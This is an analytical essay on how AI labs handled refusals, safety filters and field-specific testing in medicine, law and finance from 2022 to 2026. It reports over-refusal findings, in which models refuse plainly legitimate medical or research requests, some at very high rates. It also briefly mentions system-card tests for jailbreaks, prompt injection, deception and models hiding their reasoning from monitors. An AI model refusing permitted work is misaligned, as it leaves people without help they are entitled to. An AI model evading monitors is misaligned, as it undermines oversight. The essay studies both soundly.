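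Anthropic overtook OpenAI's quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 with a narrower range of products and far fewer consumers, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't simply favour the broadest possible product. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the biggest driver of the company's growth. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Friar credited its third-quarter growth to coding, cybersecurity products and AI agents for businesses, and in September she said OpenAI was pushing into specialised industries (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*). In December, the company was telling employees to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

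A general product is different from a general model, though ChatGPT is both. Claude Code is a more specialised product, but it runs on the same models that answer medical questions. The revenue figures suggest that labs have a commercial incentive to build one general model and sell it in several forms. Their support for the claim about general products comes mainly from ChatGPT.

A lab that sells specialised products may also compete with its own customers and lose some of their business. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. A lab that stays general can sell to every company in a field. Anthropic presumably thought the legal market was worth losing some customers.

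### Were specialised models better?

Labs might also have chosen general models because they worked, though in early 2023 that was still in doubt for medicine. Google had made a specialised model, Med-PaLM 2, by tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. Singhal, Tu and colleagues reported in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) that it answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a multiple-choice test modelled on the American medical licensing exam. In a test closer to domain-specific assurance, they had doctors compare the model's answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers written by other doctors. The doctors preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria.

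Later that year Microsoft researchers tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 without any medical training of the model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) left GPT-4 as it was and changed only the prompt. Their method, Medprompt, had three parts:

- For each exam question, software found the five most similar questions in a training set and put them in the prompt as examples.
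- Each example came with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written itself. The researchers discarded the reasoning whenever it led to a wrong answer.
- GPT-4 then answered the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer won.

GPT-4 scored about 82% on MedQA with a plain prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. Using Medprompt, it also beat the specialised models on all nine medical question sets the researchers used.

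The study couldn't show whether medical tuning would have improved GPT-4 further, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models and GPT-4 may simply have been the stronger one. Testing the effect of tuning requires comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for a group of openly available models. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical version did better in about 12% of comparisons and worse in about 38%, and the rest were statistical ties.

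Meanwhile, general models kept improving. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model, scored about 96% on MedQA with an ordinary prompt. A year of ordinary progress had improved performance more than the elaborate prompting had. This was a good argument against assigning researchers to build a separate model for each profession.

In December 2023 Google began selling MedLM, a pair of medical models based on Med-PaLM 2, to approved healthcare customers in the United States. It retired MedLM in 2025, by which time its general Gemini models were far stronger than PaLM 2. That year it also released MedGemma, a family of smaller medical models that developers can download and adapt. Google told developers to validate these models for their own use, which left most of the checking to them.

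Other companies still specialise general models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Sacra. Specialising this way can cut costs and give a company more control over how the model behaves.

These exam scores don't show that a model is safe to use. A model that picks the right option 96% of the time may still give bad advice to someone who describes her symptoms vaguely and leaves out the important one. The technical results explain why a lab would train one model for everything, but not why it would test that model less thoroughly for each job. If anything, a lab that saves the cost of a separate medical model has more money left for medical testing.

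### What it would cost to check each use

The usual answer is that there are too many jobs to test. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this explains.

Suppose a safeguard that covers the whole model, such as a filter plus refusal training, costs $20 million a year however many uses the model has, while good evidence about one defined use costs $2 million a year. At 10 uses, checking each one costs as much as the safeguard. For an assistant with 1,000 uses, the evidence would cost $2 billion a year, which is twice the product's total profit if each use earns an average of $1 million a year.

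The lab can't check everything. But the safeguard and the evidence serve different purposes, so the lab shouldn't choose between them on cost alone. It should pay for evidence about a use whenever that evidence is worth more than its cost, c, whether through extra sales or avoided losses. We assume good evidence raises the profit from a use by 10%.

| Invented use | Yearly profit | Yearly value of evidence | Yearly cost of evidence | Worth paying? |
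|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing wedding speeches | $1 million | $0.1 million | $2 million | No |
| Explaining blood tests | $60 million | $6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Advising on drug doses | $1 million | $5.1 million | $2 million | Yes |

Blood tests pass because they bring in a lot of money, and drug doses pass because of liability. If the chance of a $500 million loss in court is 2% a year, as assumed in the table, and the evidence and resulting fixes cut it to 1%, they save an average of $5 million a year.

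The thesis's second claim, that generality makes it impractical to check each use, therefore holds only for the many small, fairly harmless uses. A lab with this product would still have good reason to check the few uses that earn the most or could do the most damage.

How few uses are worth checking depends on what counts as one use. Health, for example, may need separate evidence for each kind of patient and complaint. Suppose it earns $300 million a year, spread evenly over 50 narrower uses. Each earns $6 million, so evidence about it is worth $0.6 million, which is too little for the lab to pay for any of them. On these numbers, and leaving liability aside, a use must earn at least $20 million to be worth checking. This is a stronger defence of the labs than simply saying that their products have many uses.

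Evidence also goes out of date when labs release new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. If a lab replaces its model twice a year and has to redo each study, c doubles to $4 million. Blood tests and drug doses still pass, but by a much smaller margin. A specialised vendor can sometimes keep using an older model for longer, if the lab still offers it.

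Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average. A $2 million study for each customer would consume nearly all of that revenue. But five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a study for each of those would cost $10 million in total, a tiny fraction of the revenue they supplied. Fewer studies might also be enough for the larger group, since thousands of customers may be using Claude to write the same kinds of software and could share the evidence.

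The model probably understates the cost of refusals. A safeguard that covers every use costs more as the number of uses grows, because it declines more harmless requests by mistake, and each one may lose a sale. Enforcing the rules costs revenue too. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though some of those customers may have broken terms that have little to do with safety.

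In the model, liability matters most when it falls on the lab. If a hospital or software vendor bears the loss from a wrong dose, the $5 million saving belongs to that company, and the lab no longer has a reason to pay. The deployer's calculation is also much simpler, because it has one use to check, knows who its customers are, and gets the lab's safeguards as part of the price of the AI model. A lab that sells the same AI model to thousands of deployers can reasonably expect some of them to pay for evidence that it wouldn't buy itself. When people ask ChatGPT directly about their medication, there is no deployer to pay for that evidence.

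## One refusal policy for every use, and its loosening, 2022 to 2026

No deployer limits ChatGPT to one subject, so its rules have to cover every subject, including medication, tax returns, wedding speeches and bomb-making. OpenAI at first enforced these rules largely by training its models to refuse requests, and has since put a lot of work into making them refuse less.

### How a lab trains a model to refuse

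OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which came out with the model in March 2023, describes the process in unusual detail. OpenAI finished the first stage of training in August 2022 and spent six months on safety work before the launch. Its method had five parts:

1. OpenAI wrote policies on what the model should not produce and turned them into rubrics, which are multiple-choice forms for grading a reply. One option on a rubric was a refusal that gave no reasons and contained nothing harmful.
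2. It collected requests to train on. Most came from users who had consented. Others came from AI models or from red-teamers, the experts OpenAI recruited to attack the model. Software and human reviewers sorted the requests by subject.
3. Contractors wrote good replies to some requests and ranked the model's own replies to others from best to worst. OpenAI told them to favour refusals for certain classes of request, and appropriate answers on sensitive subjects such as medical and legal advice.
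4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate the written replies. It also trained a separate "reward model" to predict which replies the contractors would prefer, and adjusted GPT-4 to score well with it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A GPT-4 classifier also graded replies against the rubrics, which let OpenAI reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to safe ones.
5. OpenAI added filters that flagged text breaking its policies. It used them to find and ban persistent offenders, and deployers could use some of the same filters to block text in their own products.

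Later methods gave AI models a larger part in applying refusal policies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained o1 and o3, two models designed to reason before answering, to work through the written policy in their reasoning and then decide whether to comply.

OpenAI knew that harm often depends on how people use a text. The system card gives the example of "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. OpenAI wrote that it therefore concentrated on content that could do harm in any context, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and help with planning violence. This list overlaps heavily with the content categories it had given developers in 2021. OpenAI added that training the model itself reduces reliance on monitoring and on filters in individual products.

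This is some of the best support for the claim that labs relied on model-wide refusals because their products had so many uses. OpenAI had one model and could not see the context of each use, so it worked on the harms that depended least on context.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-4

On a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice and self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. On a public test in which models complete the beginnings of sentences from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

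The 29% figure measures compliance with OpenAI's policies, not accuracy. OpenAI worked on accuracy separately, by training the model on answers that users had flagged as false. In its internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts in open conversation, and 29 points higher when it had to stick to a supplied text. These general tests didn't establish an error rate for medicine or any other field.

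The card says that refusals and data filtering can't effectively fix some problems, including differences in how well a model performs for different groups. It also recommends that developers of language models, OpenAI included, design their tests around who the users are, what the specific use is and where the model will run, which is close to domain-specific assurance. In the technical report that accompanied the card, OpenAI (2023) told readers to take care with the model's output wherever reliability was important. OpenAI had therefore recognized by March 2023 that refusals weren't enough, and it left much of the responsibility for the remaining problems to the people using the model.

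### When a model refuses too much

Training a model to refuse tends to make it refuse harmless requests too. OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 had become "overly cautious in certain ways". To correct this, OpenAI had AI models rewrite disallowed requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, then trained GPT-4 not to refuse those.

Tests of over-refusal use the same idea. Researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many the model declines. XSTest, an early example from 2023, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, a routine task.

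Labs now publish similar figures. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules. A year later Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

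Outside researchers have found much higher rates, mainly because they choose harder requests:

- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.
- *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested AI agents on whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back wrongly in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead wrongly in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.
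- *RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts about biological research. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that its researchers had written to be plainly legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones.

GPT-5.5 may have been reacting to the subject of the requests more than to their risk, since a model that weighed danger sensibly would have refused the borderline requests more often. Similarly, across the 72 models in the study of robots, over-refusal had almost no relationship with how often a model carried out a harmful instruction. This suggests that labs can often reduce over-refusal without making a model more dangerous.

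Labs also have a commercial reason to loosen refusals, since each mistaken refusal may lose a sale. In their technical documents, though, they describe mistaken refusals as a problem of usefulness or false positives, and rarely mention sales. Part of the pressure may have come from researchers who thought their models were giving bad answers. Either way, the pressure was to refuse less, which complicates any simple claim that commercial pressure caused refusals.

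### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its policy of having models either answer a request in full or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explain why with a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The user asks what current, battery and wiring will set it off reliably from 25 metres away. o3 answered in full when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information. The model had learned to respond according to the user's apparent intention, which a change of wording could disguise.

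The new method, which OpenAI called safe completions and used for GPT-5, judges the reply. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect of multiplying:

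| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact currents, wiring and failure rate | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Fireworks safety standards and where to find the data, with no figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A dangerous reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets very little, so the best strategy is to help as much as the policy allows. GPT-5's actual reply to the fireworks question resembled the one in the third row.

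OpenAI also changed the policy itself. The old rule required the model to refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rule, the model considers whether its reply would make harm materially easier. A user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no usable instructions. Yuan and colleagues thought the old rule had suited early models such as GPT-4 and that newer ones could handle finer distinctions. On that account, better technology was at least one cause of the loosening.

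OpenAI tested the method in two ways. The cleaner comparison was between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The other was between o3 and GPT-5, which also differed in many other respects. AI models graded the replies to about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests on safety-related subjects. For requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3. The smaller model also improved on these requests, but it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

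GPT-5's unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than o3's. On questions with a possible link to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI measured it. Its four-point scale gave a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, while a refusal that explained the risks could score one point higher. The smaller model gained just over one point on malicious requests, and more informative refusals could account for most of that. The human ratings are more convincing. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts. In the cleaner comparison, they found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, with the rest ties, and they rated the two about equally safe.

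Safe completions made OpenAI's refusals less crude, but the method still applied one policy to the whole model. The test prompts were about crime, sex, hatred and private information, so the results don't measure the quality of medical or legal advice. If GPT-5 recommended the wrong dose of a common painkiller and no rule forbade the answer, it could still get a perfect safety score. Its helpfulness score would drop only if a grader noticed the mistake.

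### Regulated advice and the missing disclaimers

OpenAI has dealt with everyday medical and legal questions through a separate rule. The company says it first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and heavily revised it in February 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February version's rules, including "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which deployers could override. Another rule was that no topic is off limits, apart from the Spec's explicit prohibitions.

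The Spec's rule on advice hardly changed between February and October 2025, so the Spec had allowed answers to medical questions since at least February. OpenAI also stated the same three goals for the Spec at the start of the February, April and October versions, including protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. A rule about who may give medical advice fits that goal well.

Medical disclaimers were disappearing from models' answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 questions that patients often type into search engines, covering symptoms, emergencies, drugs, mental health and test results. They also used 1,500 medical images, made up of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Between February and April 2025, they gave each question and image to a range of models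 three times and checked the answers for explicit disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

| Models released in | Answers to questions with a disclaimer | Answers about images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The fall looks real, but its exact size is less reliable. The only model from 2022 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers tested whatever version OpenAI still offered in 2025. The mix of companies also changed from year to year. Sharma and colleagues report a statistically significant downward trend, but it seems to rest on just four yearly averages. Comparing only OpenAI's models is fairer because the company stays the same. Their rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and then to zero for GPT-4.5.

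Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Labs may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings, but the correlation could also arise just because newer models were both more accurate and less likely to warn. The researchers said they couldn't identify the cause because labs don't publish how these safeguards work. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause, since repeated warnings annoy users, but the study contains no direct evidence for it.

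The largest caveat is that Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). In July 2025 they gave four models 227 questions from real patients who had symptoms but no diagnosis. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more urgent when the symptoms were. An AI model did most of the rating, and its ratings agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors on a sample.

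Both studies included xAI's Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the patient, explicitly or urgently, to see a professional. The studies also used different questions, and a person with an undiagnosed pain needs a doctor more than a person looking up a drug interaction. Still, the models had probably dropped disclaimers about being unqualified but kept referring people to doctors. OpenAI's rule accepts either a disclaimer or a referral, though a referral is far more useful to a woman with a tight chest.

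Disclaimers also vary a lot with the prompt. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found almost none in the same model's later answers about mammograms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every written answer and in none of its answers about images. This pattern would be unlikely if the labs had set a standard for medical caution and tested their models against it.

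Outright refusals of medical questions were rare by 2026. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and none were in English. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined requests in 14 categories of possible harm. Models declined about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, the lowest rate of any category.

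### Can a general filter catch a specialist's mistake?

A looser refusal policy might still protect people in particular fields if general-purpose filters recognised the dangers there. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested this at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. They first listed the risks in financial services, including leaking confidential information, recommending trades and helping with market abuse, as well as familiar problems such as offensive language.

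Staff with backgrounds in finance, security and AI then attacked several question-answering systems with 10,400 inputs, and trained annotators marked 5,898 of these as unsafe. The researchers ran four openly available filters on the inputs and on 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block. They tried each filter with its normal instructions and again with instructions expanded to cover the financial risks.

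| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught: normal | False alarms: normal | Unsafe inputs caught: expanded | False alarms: expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS (Nvidia) | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

With normal instructions, the filters caught at most 22% of the unsafe inputs and at most 12% of the systems' unsafe replies. Adding a description of the financial risks to ShieldGemma's instructions helped it catch more, but it then blocked nearly a third of ordinary business questions, which would make a product unusable.

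Gehrmann and colleagues call this a "safety gap". Their totals somewhat exaggerate it, because the list includes inputs that are unsafe only by Bloomberg's definition, such as questions unrelated to finance. But the filters did badly on the core financial risks too. With normal instructions, they caught between 16% and 43% of inputs about misconduct, and at most 32% of those seeking recommendations about trades or firms. Almost none of the filters flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a popular investment fund.

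That question is harmless when a curious person asks ChatGPT, but it becomes a compliance problem when a broker's software answers it for a client. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a general filter can't be expected to block the question without information about the product.

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a wider test, is more favorable to general filters. It compared 19 filters on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, generated from over 150 official policies. The finance examples covered fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and the legal ones covered matters such as forged documents and fabricated evidence. OpenAI's newer moderation filter caught 9% of the unsafe finance examples and 5% of the unsafe legal ones, and Microsoft's Azure filter caught almost none. But the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% and 74%, respectively.

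General filters can therefore recognise professional misconduct if their makers train them to. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM had focused on regulated business content. IBM sells mostly to companies, so its customers may have influenced what it chose to detect, just as OpenAI's filter reflects the hate, violence and sexual content that a consumer product attracts. This is a guess from one set of synthetic examples, but it fits the view that what a company sells affects where it puts its safety effort.

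Safety filters appear to work better still in medicine, at least against crude dangers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma 1.3%. The harmful queries were harmful in themselves, so they were far easier to spot than a routine question about buying a fund. The study also gave filters no credit for safe guidance when they blocked a request, since the person asking received no clinical help.

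All these filters detect forbidden requests or text. Even Granite Guardian can't determine whether an answer about pensions suits the person who asked, or whether a contract clause is valid in Ohio.

### Where models still refuse in 2026

In June 2026, after several years of loosening, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict filters. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model through the API soon afterwards. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the medical exam questions in MedQA, while GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models each refused at most 0.4%. On a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% and the other three refused none.

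The MedQA questions weren't too hard for Fable 5. When it answered one, it was right 96.6% of the time, at least as often as the other three models. Of the 258 questions it refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.

The refused questions suggest that the filters were aimed at something other than medical advice. On MedQA, 92.3% of them came from the part of the exam that covers basic science. Many of the refusals came back as empty replies, which is what a separate filter would produce if it stopped a request before the model could answer. Rewording the rare-disease prompt made little difference: Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before. It continued to refuse almost every case from a collection made up largely of inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only about half of those from another source, where the cases it answered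 were nearly all autoimmune diseases in adults. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute this contrast to their original prompt, but their counts match the reworded one.)

A filter meant to stop people developing biological weapons could easily produce this pattern of refusals, because questions about enzymes and receptors resemble research biology. A fear of giving bad medical advice would have produced nearly the opposite, with most refusals on questions about patients. Concern about catastrophic risk explains Fable 5's refusals much better than the number of uses the model serves.

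Customers disliked some of the new restrictions. At the launch, users accused Anthropic of hiding a safeguard that limited the model's help with building advanced AI. The company apologised and made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update to reduce biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over. The update cut these by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, and the company expected far fewer interruptions for people asking about symptoms or lab results. If Fable 5's refusals on MedQA fell by the same proportion, the rate would be about 2.6%, still several times that of the earlier Claude models.

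Other evidence from August suggests that Anthropic's models were refusing few health questions by then, though slightly more than their competitors. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, most of them about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patients. Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none.

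"Broad refusal" therefore fairly describes how labs handled suspicious-looking requests from 2022 until about the middle of 2025, when OpenAI adopted safe completions. It no longer fits 2026, when strict refusals were concentrated in a few areas such as biology and cybersecurity and mostly affected medicine by accident. It may never have fit ordinary medical questions. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to answer them appropriately, and the older models in these studies seldom refused them, though none of the studies measured how often ChatGPT did so in its first year. By 2026, these users needed evidence that the answers were right more than they needed protection from unnecessary refusals.

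## What the labs' safety research and testing covered, 2020 to 2026

What labs call safety work includes training models to refuse, publishing research on understanding and controlling models, and testing each new model before release. Two groups of researchers have counted the research papers, and the labs describe the tests in their system cards.

### A count of 9,439 papers

The larger count is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities.

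To find the safety papers, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which kept about half of the papers. They then used one of OpenAI's smaller models to check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. The model also sorted each of those into one of eight categories, such as testing and evaluation, or alignment (work on making models behave as people intend).

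Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors. By this measure, safety made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety research in general. But they increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and left ethics and bias mostly to the universities.

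Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search on all 9,439 papers to find work on eight high-stakes areas. The table shows four of these areas.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| All eight areas | 217 | 67 |
| Share of all generative AI papers | 6% | 4% |

(The text of the paper gives 57 university papers on medicine, but its own table gives 53.)

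The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, including papers unrelated to safety. The AI Disclosures Project, the research group behind the study, misread the figure in its own summary. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. But only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were safety papers. Applying the equivalent percentages to all eight areas gives about 114 safety papers, or roughly a sixth of all the safety papers after the adjustment for authorship. Some papers may appear in more than one area, and the percentages combine companies with universities, so the companies' own share could be higher or lower.

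The keywords for research on accuracy included hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and coding errors. Companies published nearly as many papers in this area as universities did, but less than half as many papers overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of their output. Medicine's share of the universities' output was about two and a half times its share of the companies'. This pattern fits OpenAI's incentive with GPT-3 to work on improvements that reach every customer at once.

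The keyword search is crude, however. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues list the terms "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". A study of the advice patients get from a chatbot could easily use none of these words, while a paper on automating hospital paperwork would count.

The study also covers only published work and leaves out system cards. Strauss and colleagues suspect that Google DeepMind has been publishing less for competitive reasons. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although labs rely heavily on filters, so the number of papers on medicine may also be a poor guide to how much medical testing labs do.

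Strauss and colleagues also found little or no published research on how widely or how well developers who deploy labs' models put protections in place. They point out that many of the protections in ChatGPT or Claude may be missing when a developer uses the same model through the API, where safety becomes the developer's responsibility. If labs did pass domain-specific assurance on to deployers, hardly anyone has checked whether deployers are doing it.

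### What three labs published on large-scale risks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a narrower count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers, then assigned each paper to the one category that fitted best.

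| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Everything else, such as honesty and power-seeking | 11 |

None of the categories concerns how well a model works in medicine, law or finance. But Delaney and colleagues only looked for research that could prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, so they would have excluded a paper on drug doses. Their review shows what the labs studied when they were worried about large-scale risks, but it can't show that the labs neglected work on medicine, law or finance.

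Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research, apart from improving safety, helps a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulations, and the usefulness of its products. The largest category does well on reputation and usefulness. OpenAI found with InstructGPT that training on human feedback can make a model more popular with customers as well as safer, so either safety or sales alone might have been enough reason for a company to fund this research.

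Interpretability research is harder to explain by sales, since few customers would pay more for a model because someone understands how it works internally. But it may look more prominent than it is. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while robustness research might teach attackers how to defeat a defence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic test before release

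System cards fill part of the gap, because they describe tests that never become papers. The next table sorts tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) by what a worrying result would show.

| Kind of test | A worrying result shows that the model... | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | gives help that the company's policies forbid, or declines a harmless request | Difficult requests based on real use, over-refusal, rules for users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusals) |
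| Catastrophic risk | could help to cause harm on a very large scale | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, using AI to improve AI |
| Honesty and autonomy | misleads people or acts beyond its instructions | Deception about coding work, a broken search tool, ignoring restrictions, evading monitors, prompt injection (obeying instructions that an outsider has planted in, say, a web page) |
| Performance in a field | does badly at a job in one profession or subject | HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and simulated conversations about mental health |

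Some tests could go in two rows. For example, OpenAI's test of how the model responds to hints of self-harm partly concerns mental health, but it belongs with refusals because OpenAI grades the replies against its safety policies. Tests for hallucinations don't fit in any row because they measure accuracy regardless of subject.

Going by its table of contents, the GPT-6 Astra card has about 53 pages on honesty and autonomy, 8 on refusals, 2 on health and 1 on hallucinations. The section on catastrophic risk starts on page 71. In the GPT-6.2 card, biological capabilities alone run from page 7 to page 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). These differences are large enough to suggest what OpenAI most wanted to tell its readers, but page counts are a poor measure of effort, since it takes longer to explain how a model might deceive its monitors than to report a score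 on a health test.

OpenAI opened the September card with seven points it called the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They covered cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring the model for misbehaviour, the model's growing ability to hide its reasoning from monitors, its conduct in browsers and workplaces, and its responses to risky requests and to teenagers. None covered whether the model's advice in medicine or any other field was correct.

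The refusal tests were also not designed to measure how often models fail ordinary users. OpenAI built its main set around cases its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average use. Hard cases are a sensible way to compare one model with the next, but domain-specific assurance requires something closer to the Dutch telephone study, which followed the people who called.

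Coverage of health in these documents has grown since 2023. The GPT-4 card gave no error rate for medicine. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests on mental health and emotional reliance. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included HealthBench and two mental-health tests alongside those for refusals and alignment. Health takes up a small part of the cards, but OpenAI has been publishing more tests of performance in this field, the opposite of what the fourth claim of the thesis would predict.

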